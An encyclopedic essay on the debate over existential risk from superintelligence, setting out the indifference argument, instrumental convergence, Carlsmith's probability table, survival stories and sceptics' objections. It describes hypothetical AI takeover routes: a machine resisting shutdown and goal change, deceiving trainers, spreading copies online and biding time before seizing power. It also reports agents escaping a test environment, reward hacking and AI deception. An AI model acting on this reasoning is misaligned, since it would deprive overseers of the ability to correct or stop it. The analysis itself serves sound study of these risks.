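# Evil or indifferent superintelligence: the case for the danger, and why some researchers give it little credence

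## What the scenarios are and what it means to doubt them

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe. The worry mostly concerns machines that do not exist yet, and experts disagree about it unusually sharply. Some put the chance of extinction within ten years above one in ten. Others consider the scenario a fantasy that distracts from the harm AI already does.

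The dispute centres on the word *superintelligence*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. In Bostrom's view, the scientific community does not qualify either, because it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect; nobody can have a conversation with it. To qualify, an AI would have to far exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including planning and research.

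*Generative AI* refers to systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that developers train on large bodies of data to produce text, images, sound, video or code. An *agent* is such a system that has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *Misalignment* means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, and *alignment* is the work of preventing that. Saying that a machine has "aims" does not imply that it has feelings or consciousness. A chess program aims at checkmate in the sense that it keeps finding moves towards it, whatever its opponent does.

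### Malice, indifference and misuse

Popular discussion runs together three stories about how AI could destroy or subjugate people.

In the malice scenario, the machine wants to hurt people. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball traces this idea in fiction from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose factory-made workers rebel and wipe out humanity, to Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

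In the indifference scenario, the machine pursues a goal that gives no weight to people, and they die or lose power as a side effect. In Bostrom's illustration, now the standard one, a well-meaning team makes a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and the result is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Neither the team nor the machine is malicious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for the danger longer than almost anyone, made this point to the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted it. As Caplan (2016) reproduced the argument, the paperclip maker does not hate you, but your body contains atoms that it can use. Caplan granted at least that AIs are not "automatically nice".

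In misuse scenarios, people use AI to do evil. The system does what its user wants, so it need not be misaligned, and it need not be superintelligent either. Ball says malign actors could use AI to spread disinformation and disrupt essential internet resources. He adds that AI could help with bioweapons, though he suspects this would be hard in practice. Misuse can also happen on the largest scale. Bostrom warned in 2003 that the developers of a superintelligence might build it to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it.

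Most of those who warn of extinction have indifference in mind. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that human survival requires scarce resources, and that an AI may have other uses for them. A superintelligence with access to data networks and robots could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and people would be unlikely to survive if using that energy elsewhere served its goals better than supporting human life. Yudkowsky and colleagues dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction, since it has AIs spontaneously develop a primate's resentment of low status.

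The indifference scenario appeals partly because it assumes less than the malice scenario. It requires only that developers fail to instil a strong enough concern for people, whereas malice requires a quite specific aim, directed at people, that somebody builds or training produces by accident. Indifference leads to catastrophe only if several further premises about goals, power and human control also hold, and sceptics dispute all of them. But the distinction between malice and indifference does rule out some easy replies. Proving that machines cannot hate would not refute the paperclip story, which doesn't depend on hatred. Someone who says that the real danger is the people who own the machines may well be right about misuse, but has not yet given a reason to think indifference harmless.

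### From Good to the Statement on AI Risk

The idea began as a hopeful one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) wrote that the survival of man depended on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that could easily outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that after the first ultraintelligent machine people would never have to invent anything again, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

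Most of the later worry expands on Good's proviso. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, complained in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had caught the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He listed physical extinction as one possibility, and not necessarily the scariest. He did not expect confinement to work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free. He also argued that rules strict enough to make the machine safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favour the rivals. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after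 2030, so his forecast period, unlike Good's, has not yet ended.

Good and Vinge wrote mainly about speed and control, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked what the machine would be trying to do. In 2003 Bostrom proposed giving it philanthropic values from the start. He thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, because it could then help against other dangers, such as war fought with advanced nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked towards what it called "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose benevolent motives would stay stable as it rewrote itself.

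Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide public in 2014. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, described its three parts as covering the paths by which superintelligence might arrive, its dangers, and strategies for dealing with them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, and from then on the warning came partly from the companies building the technology.

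### How developers make current models

Both sides now argue from the way developers make today's language models. In the first stage, pretraining, engineers have a neural network (in effect, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. After each guess, an algorithm changes the numbers to make the right word slightly more probable. After trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. In fine-tuning, developers then train it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as helpful answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a human rater or an automatic test scores them, and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores.

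No one writes an aim into the system directly at any stage of training. This worries people who fear misalignment, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and a system might score well for reasons its developers never intended. Many sceptics find the same procedure reassuring. They say that a network trained on human writing has absorbed a good deal of human morality, and that evolution never gave it a drive to survive or dominate. Some of the disagreement is about reinforcement learning, which trains a model to get results, whereas pretraining trains it to imitate.

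### Improbable, or low on the list

A *credence* is the degree of belief, from 0 to 100%, that a person gives to a claim. Strictly, giving the danger "little credence" means thinking it improbable. But people who use the phrase often also mean that the danger deserves low priority whatever its probability, and a person can hold either belief without the other.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a thousand thinks the scenario very improbable, but may well want governments to spend heavily on preventing it, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million deaths in expectation. Bostrom reasoned this way in 2003, when he wrote that superintelligence would merit serious consideration even for a person who saw only a small probability of its coming soon. Funders have acted on similar grounds. *Potential risks from advanced artificial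 intelligence*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains that its staff thought the topic worth investigating because the potential stakes were high and it seemed to get little attention.

An official may accept a chance of one in ten and still spend her budget on AI-enabled fraud, because she knows how to catch fraudsters and believes that nobody yet knows how to lower the one in ten. Her position is coherent, but much depends on whether she is right that nothing useful can be done. Some published scepticism likewise does not depend entirely on the probability being low. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argues in Ball's article that designing regulations around a future fantasy means losing sight of "where the real power lies". The word "fantasy" suggests that he also thinks the scenario improbable. But his objection is to what such regulation does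 to present politics, and it would keep some of its force if the probability were higher than he supposes. Ball writes that the real counter-argument is about framing and has little to do with numbers.

The two beliefs also depend on different evidence. The behavior of AI systems bears mainly on how probable the scenarios are. How much priority they deserve depends partly on whether talk of extinction takes money and political attention from other problems, and a person could settle that question without forming any view about superintelligence.

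### The dispute since September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduced posts in which he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People were ready to listen because two months earlier OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

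Coxon's claim was narrower than many of the headlines. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*; he feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises an Axios interview in which he said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left before his shares vested. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about where the pressure to race would lead.

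Senior people backed him within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put his own probability of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hinton told the BBC on 9 September that such an estimate was not unreasonable. Paul Christiano's support is more striking because he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce it.

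Sceptics answered just as fast. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon's account of what people inside the two companies think, but denies that their technical skill gives them special knowledge of how the wider world works or how wars go. Marcus expects superintelligence eventually, but says nobody has explained with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine, even one with a motive, would kill every last human. He also thinks that a decade of such warnings has mostly made the AI companies richer. His point about expertise seems sound as far as it goes, since Coxon and Hubinger are good evidence that the fear is sincere but much weaker evidence that it is correct. In Ball's article, the linguist Emily Bender objects to the way the news constructs expertise, and Ball adds that interviewers are credulous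 towards industry insiders while critics end up in a "sceptics box".

That same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". He had in mind a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with Claude's help. Nobody had checked the proof, one of Wang's main pieces of evidence, when Giella (2026) reported on the post the next day in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, or of a superintelligence a thousand times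 more capable than they are. He also rejected his industry's common habit of treating superintelligence as inevitable, and said that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. In a second post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months as a sign that the company takes safety seriously.

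Elon Musk wrote on the same day that superintelligence had already arrived, as Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* noted. Common Dreams collected less friendly reactions. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with the main point of Wang's essay but observed that Wang had said nothing about Meta slowing down, or about governments making it do so. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk that superintelligence was coming, and that the danger lay in the "technofascists" who control the software.

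## The case that an indifferent superintelligence would be dangerous

Indifference alone harms nobody. A pocket calculator is indifferent to people. Getting from an indifferent machine to the end of humanity takes six premises, which people who fear that outcome would put roughly like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
2. Somebody will build one and put it to work.
3. Its aims will probably differ from the ones its developers intended.
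4. Most such aims would give it a reason to gain power and to resist correction.
5. It could succeed, even against people who were trying to stop it.
6. The result would be lasting.

Premise 1 is supported by the physical limits of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip's clock ticks about two billion times, and the brain's signals travel about a million times more slowly than light. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on such risks, Joseph Carlsmith concluded from figures like these that human ability is nowhere near a hard limit. Fast parts don't guarantee good thinking, so the figures show only that a mind need not have the brain's particular limits.

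Premise 2 looks less speculative than it did when Good and Vinge were writing, because companies now announce superintelligence as their goal. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that developing it was "now in sight" (The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*). In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the recommendation as a sign that the US government already believes it is in a race.

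Carlsmith thinks people would be tempted to use an indifferent superintelligence even if everyone knew it was dangerous. He imagines that scientists create chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where the animals do intellectual work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about being helpful, and they would seize power if that got them more food. But they can design a vaccine during a pandemic, or a winning strategy for a Senate race. Carlsmith expects that somebody would use them anyway, and that anyone who refused would lose to those using them.

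### Goals, means and paperclips

Bostrom set out two of the argument's standard ideas in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, not as a means to something else.

Suppose a programmer sets a machine the goal of losing at chess. Making the machine cleverer will make it better at losing. It won't conclude that it ought to win, or that relieving poverty would be a worthier goal, even if it comes to understand what people mean by "worthier". Carlsmith, who uses this example, cautions that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible in principle, a point he first heard from the philosopher David Chalmers. In practice, intelligence and decent goals might still tend to go together,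 depending on how people build the machines. The thesis therefore means we can't assume that a sufficiently clever machine would be bound to see that killing people is wrong, but it gives no reason to expect the machine to have a bad goal.

The other tool is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that most final goals give a reason to seek survival, resources and freedom from interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro first made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expected such a system to try to understand and improve itself, protect its goal from modification and itself from damage, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

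Bostrom's paperclip machine shows how these tendencies could arise without anyone programming them in. The machine uses a model of the world to estimate how many paperclips each available plan would produce, and it carries out the plan with the highest estimate, regardless of the plan's other effects.

If an engineer switches the machine off tomorrow, it will make no paperclips the day after, so a plan that leaves the off switch within the engineer's reach scores lower than an otherwise identical plan that doesn't. The machine would therefore choose the second plan, even without any fear of death. It would also protect its goal, because if the engineers reprogrammed it to make staples, the future would contain fewer paperclips. Plans that gather money, computers and steel score higher because these all help to make paperclips. People occupy land and use energy that could go into paperclips,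 but the more pressing problem for the machine is that they might switch it off. Carlsmith makes the same point about AI in general, arguing that a machine could be dangerous to humans who compete with it or threaten its plans, even if it had no use for the atoms in their bodies.

Such a machine might behave well for a long time, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose honest work in the factory would yield ten billion paperclips over the machine's lifetime, a successful takeover would yield a billion billion, and a failed attempt would yield none because the engineers would scrap the machine. If an attempt has one chance in a billion of succeeding, it would yield a billion paperclips on average, so the machine keeps doing honest work. At one chance in a million, the average rises to a thousand billion, which is more than honest work would yield. The machine would do better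 still to wait and improve its odds first.

The same numbers show how much depends on the words "as many as possible". A machine whose goal was ten billion paperclips and no more would gain almost nothing from a takeover, since it could already make that many by honest work. Convergence is strongest for goals that more resources always help achieve, and a surprising number of innocent goals are like that. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann Hypothesis might consume the Earth to build computers for the search. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists a few exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to consume as little as possible or to make itself as stupid as possible. Researchers have since tried to prove formal versions of the convergence claim, and critics dispute how much the proofs cover.

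If convergence holds, a misaligned superintelligence differs from other dangerous technology because it has a goal and a model of the world, and so could try to evade people's efforts to remove it. Nuclear contamination, Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to avoid the cleaners.

### Many aims fit the same training

Nobody intends to build a paperclip maximiser, so the argument needs a reason to expect aims that nobody intended.

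An AI can acquire goals its developers didn't intend if they train it on the wrong objective. Reinforcement learning uses a score as a stand-in for what developers want, and capable systems often find ways to score well without doing what was intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Rendall and colleagues compare the developers to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose broom followed his instructions exactly but didn't do what he wanted.

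A deeper problem would remain even if the scores were perfect, because many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in training. A model trained to advise customers honestly might come to aim at helping customers, at getting the raters' approval, or at sounding like an honest adviser. A sufficiently sophisticated model might aim at something unrelated and give good advice because it works out that developers release models that do. As long as models with these four aims give the same answers in training, they get the same scores, and the algorithm has no basis for selecting one over another. They behave differently later, in situations the training didn't include. Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, showed this on a small scale in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which the coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they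 moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use an analogy with evolution in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection shaped humans by a single measure, how many copies of their genes they left behind. Yet it gave them a taste for sugar and sex rather than a concern for that measure, because for most of prehistory those tastes led to calories and children. Once people were clever enough to change their surroundings, they invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training an AI to be helpful will similarly instil a mix of preferences that happened to go with helpfulness in training, and that a superintelligence will find ways to satisfy them that have no place for people.

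The obvious objection to the comparison with evolution is that no one directed evolution. Carlsmith raised it four years before the book, against a related comparison between humanity's power over chimpanzees and a superintelligence's power over humanity. He wrote that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas humans will control much of the process that produces AI. No one was there to notice that humans were inclined to use contraceptives and select against it, but developers can watch for attempts to gain power and train against them. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that selecting very strongly against such attempts would help a lot. The Argument's reviewer, who agrees with about half of the book and has argued with Yudkowsky for years about the other half, adds that some training works perfectly well. For example, a chatbot asked what two plus two is will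 answer four every time. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if it is much harder to shape what a machine wants than to teach it arithmetic, and the reviewer finished the book as uncertain about that as before.

These replies do weaken the analogy as a prediction. But developers can train only against what they notice. As Carlsmith says, a system penalised for lying may learn not to tell lies that developers would detect. The danger grows if the system can also tell whether it is in training or in use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) lists this ability among the preconditions for the catastrophe. How much developers can see and how much a system can hide from them depend on the actual machines, so an analogy with evolution cannot settle either question.

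The Argument's reviewer also sees no proof that a superintelligence must have long-term goals, though the book mostly takes this for granted. The reviewer suggests that most people who disagree intelligently with Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining a much better version of ChatGPT, which helps to cure cancer when asked and otherwise pursues nothing, rather than a hostile machine that humans outwit. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but he expects people to build agents because so many valuable tasks require planning over time. The reviewer partly agrees, since companies already want AI employees that can work unsupervised.

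### Could it win?

The Argument's reviewer considers this the strongest part of the book. The reviewer's young children are baffled when a parent notices a puddle on the floor, glue on the five-year-old's hands and the superglue missing from the garage, and works out who spilled it. To the reviewer, human plans to trick or imprison a superintelligence look like five-year-olds' plans to steal biscuits. Even an excellent plan would need people to follow it, and people already copy code from chatbots and run it without reading it.

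Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to one between an army from the 1800s and a modern army. They also tell a story in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that causes hundreds of rare cancers, which humanity then has to ask the AI to cure. They claim that a much cleverer opponent would have many options, including some that no human has thought of. They don't predict that it would choose the virus plot in particular.

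Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could avoid being shut down by spreading copies of itself over the internet or persuading people to leave it on. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent.

Carlsmith is more cautious about an AI's ability to gain power than others who worry about the danger. He lists the means it might use, including hacking, money, persuasion, control of automated factories and new weapons, and describes the obstacles to each. An AI that tried hacking would have to beat the defences of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. Getting more computing power might require chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and some science needs laboratories and physical experiments, which are hard to hide. He warns against assuming that an AI that is "better than human" could do anything physically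 possible.

He also argues that the threat need not come from one machine with a master plan, since no single human rules the world, yet chimpanzees are powerless in it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) develop a version of this argument in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote the paper to answer the question "But how?", which is roughly Marcus's complaint that nobody has explained how a machine would kill every last human. In one of their scenarios, nobody sets out to kill humanity. Robots take over nearly all paid work, come to own property and vote, and become the main customers for one another's products. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food on it. People protest, but they have too little money and too few votes to matter, and most of them starve.

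The timetable is hard to believe, with debates about robot rights by 2028 or 2029 and unionised robots in 2030, but the mechanism doesn't depend on those dates. People need food and land, and if they have nothing to sell and cannot outvote the machines, someone else will buy the land. This only partly answers Marcus. It explains how most people might die without a plot to kill them, but the last survivors die "of starvation or other side effects", and he would ask for details of how that happens.

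### No second try

Engineers usually learn from failure, as when a bridge collapses and the next one is built better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this can't happen with superintelligence, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims would leave nobody to learn from it. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods must work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky compares the situation to a plane with an even chance of crashing, which you would ground before asking the engineers to run tests.

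It is nearly a tautology that nobody gets to try again after a permanent takeover. People dispute whether earlier failures could teach developers enough to prevent one. The Argument's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't shown that it would be too dangerous to wait for further signs. Researchers have already caught AI systems attempting complicated deceptions, and they understand the danger much better as a result. Waiting would be intolerable if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but the reviewer found that claim the weakest part of the book's argument. Still, the reviewer ends by calling it outrageous that anyone is trying to build superintelligence.

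Carlsmith thinks early, containable failures, which he calls "warning shots", could prompt more caution. Nuclear accidents led countries to cut back on reactors, and ethical objections have held back human cloning. But he gives three reasons not to rely on warning shots. Developers may fix the behaviour they saw without fixing its cause. More capable systems will be better at predicting what gets them caught, so the warnings may stop while the problem remains. And some people will carry on despite the warnings, as the history of climate change suggests. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the danger in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

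If a takeover did happen, premise 6 would need little further argument that it would last, because a machine that protects its goal and can copy itself has no obvious reason to hand power back. Whether the result would be bad is a separate question. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on very intelligent minds converging on what is right and running the world well, and he notes that intelligent humans have committed atrocities. He doesn't claim that humans have a right to rule AI forever. He says that sharing power with machines may turn out to be the right course, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

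### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith also assigned probabilities to the argument's premises, and his calculation is still the standard worked example. The premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the table, "capable agents" are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. They must also make plans using a model of the world that is good enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. Such systems could fall short of superintelligence, and the calculation doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

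| Carlsmith's premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build capable agents | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build agents that would not seek power in unintended ways than agents that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some agents in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
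| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought four of the six premises more likely than not, but multiplying all six probabilities gives only about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Greater confidence in the technology (premises 1 and 2) cannot fully explain the increase, because the product would be only 9.9% even if both premises were certain. If he was still reasoning in the same six steps, he must have become more pessimistic about at least one of the other four.

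Readers can substitute their own probabilities, and because the total is the product of them all, halving any one halves the total. Someone who is sure that capable agents are coming, but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, gets 7.9%. Someone who expects developers to solve the problem and puts premise 3 at 5% gets 0.6%, while someone who is certain of premise 3 gets 12.8%. Premises 3 and 5, which Carlsmith put at 40% each, leave the most room for disagreement, and setting both to 100% raises the total to 32%. They concern whether developers can make such systems safe and whether people can stop the unsafe ones, which are the questions on which informed people differ most.

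Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. People may treat the steps as more independent than they are, because it is hard to judge each premise while fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. People also hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the final estimate. But catastrophe could also happen without some of the premises being true, so the product is strictly a lower bound. He mentions two more reasons for doubt that the calculation doesn't reflect. Detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and the people he discusses these questions with are mostly friends and colleagues brought together by concern about AI. Rendall and colleagues report that Hadshar, after reviewing the evidence, also thought it left little room for great confidence either that the existential risk from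 misaligned power-seeking is large or that there is none.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the case to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must have been false, and the paper describes four main ways that could happen.

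*Technical plateau* means that the science proves too hard for anyone to build systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. This denies the argument's first premise. Its proponents usually argue that language models will never learn to plan, however large they grow, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles may matter for the coming decades but hardly for the coming millennia. They add that the threat may not require superintelligence, since millions of machines with human-level ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many of the weapons.

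*Cultural plateau* means that people could build such systems but ban them, so premise 2 fails. Everyone would have to agree on the danger and then resist the rewards of cheating. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is one of the more plausible routes to a ban, and they cite the Hindenburg disaster, which put an end to airships. They worry that safety work that prevents a medium-sized accident might also prevent the ban that would have followed. But many deadly technologies stay in use after accidents, and polluted air kills about seven million people a year, yet no one has banned its sources wholesale.

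Cappelen and colleagues use *alignment* to mean that powerful systems exist and have no reason to destroy humanity, which denies premise 3 or premise 4. The machines need not be kind. They might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave for space and never come back. Humanity could therefore survive an indifferent machine if its aims didn't compete with human needs, as the paperclip machine's do. Cappelen and colleagues expect that they would compete, because computing uses a lot of energy and material, and even a machine with no interest in people may resist their attempts to control it. If a company built a machine that left for space, they argue, the company would then try to build one that stayed and earned money.

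*Oversight* means that dangerous systems exist but people reliably detect them and switch them off, so premise 5 fails. Cappelen and colleagues argue, however, that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and that small risks add up. If oversight had a one in a thousand chance of failing disastrously in any year, the chance of a disastrous failure would be about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand.

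Cappelen and colleagues assume that humanity survives if any one of four protections works, so they estimate the overall danger by multiplying the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each protection has a 90% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.01%. At 50% each it is 6.25%, and at 10% each it is about 66%. They think 90% is unreasonably optimistic and conclude that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. They point out that even a reader who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will save humanity needs at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work if the plateaus don't, to keep the total from exceeding 5%.

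Their method reverses the usual burden of proof. Usually the person who predicts disaster has to defend every step, but here the person who predicts survival does. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes this as starting from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then asking what might save it. The starting point affects the estimate. Someone who knows nothing about the subject and answers "fifty-fifty" to every question gets a 6.25% chance of disaster from the four survival stories, about four times the 1.6% from Carlsmith's six premises.

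The two calculations also differ in their time spans and in what they count. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, over which almost any recurring risk becomes large. If machines governed the world but left people free to run their own lives, Carlsmith would count humanity as disempowered, but Cappelen and colleagues would count it as having survived.

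Rory Svarc, who defends the alignment story in a reply to the paper, suggests that by their own standard, Cappelen and colleagues must show that it would be unreasonable to place very high confidence in any of the four ways to survive if they are to rule out the strong optimist. Raising difficulties for a view doesn't automatically meet that demanding standard. In their answer to critics, Cappelen and colleagues insist that alignment would have to hold for thousands of years. Over such a period, they say, even nation states pose a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophe. That may well be true, but it makes the case less specific to AI and has little bearing on what will happen by 2070.

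### What the case needs

The full argument depends on the nine assumptions below. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely has to be fairly confident of all nine or have another route to disaster in mind, but someone who sees only a one in a hundred chance can be unsure of several. The list leaves out an intelligence explosion because Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't require one, though an explosion would make assumptions 1 and 8 easier to believe.

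1. **Capability.** AI can far exceed the best humans at planning, research and persuasion, or very many human-level systems can add up to the same thing.
2. **Construction.** Somebody will build such systems and put them to work, and no ban will hold.
3. **Agency.** The systems will pursue goals over long periods, and won't merely answer questions or finish short tasks.
4. **Unintended aims.** Training will leave some systems with aims that developers did not intend and do not discover in testing.
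5. **Open-ended aims.** Those aims will be of a kind that more power almost always serves, with no concern for people strong enough to restrain them.
6. **Pursuit of power.** Real trained systems will act on the reasons for seeking power that instrumental convergence describes.
7. **Decisive advantage.** Greater intelligence will bring enough practical power to defeat human opposition, including people with AI systems on their side.
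8. **Failed correction.** Warnings will come too late, or mislead people, or go unheeded.
9. **Lasting loss.** People will not regain control, and what the machines do with the world will be bad for them.

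## Doubts that superintelligence is near or possible

The case for the danger begins with the premise that people can build a superintelligence, and many sceptics question that premise. Some think intelligence isn't a single quantity that a machine could keep gaining. Others find the idea coherent but think language models will never lead to superintelligence. Still others expect AI to keep improving but see no reason why it should improve itself at a runaway pace.

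### Whether intelligence is one quantity

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate about extinction by AI. Pinker declined, calling such debates a spectator sport, and gave his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). In a passage that Alexander quotes in his reply, Pinker complains that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans to smart humans to an omniscient machine. Pinker thinks of an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that has to learn about the world by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

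A satnav finds routes better than any taxi driver, but it can't calm an angry passenger, and a faster chip would only make it find routes faster. If all intelligence were specialized in this way, there would be no single scale of intelligence along which machines could advance.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* applies the complaint to the AI companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and extrapolated to human-level AI by 2027. Both claims assume a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence. But school grades may only mark different changes that children happen to go through in order, in which case they don't provide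 a trend to extrapolate.

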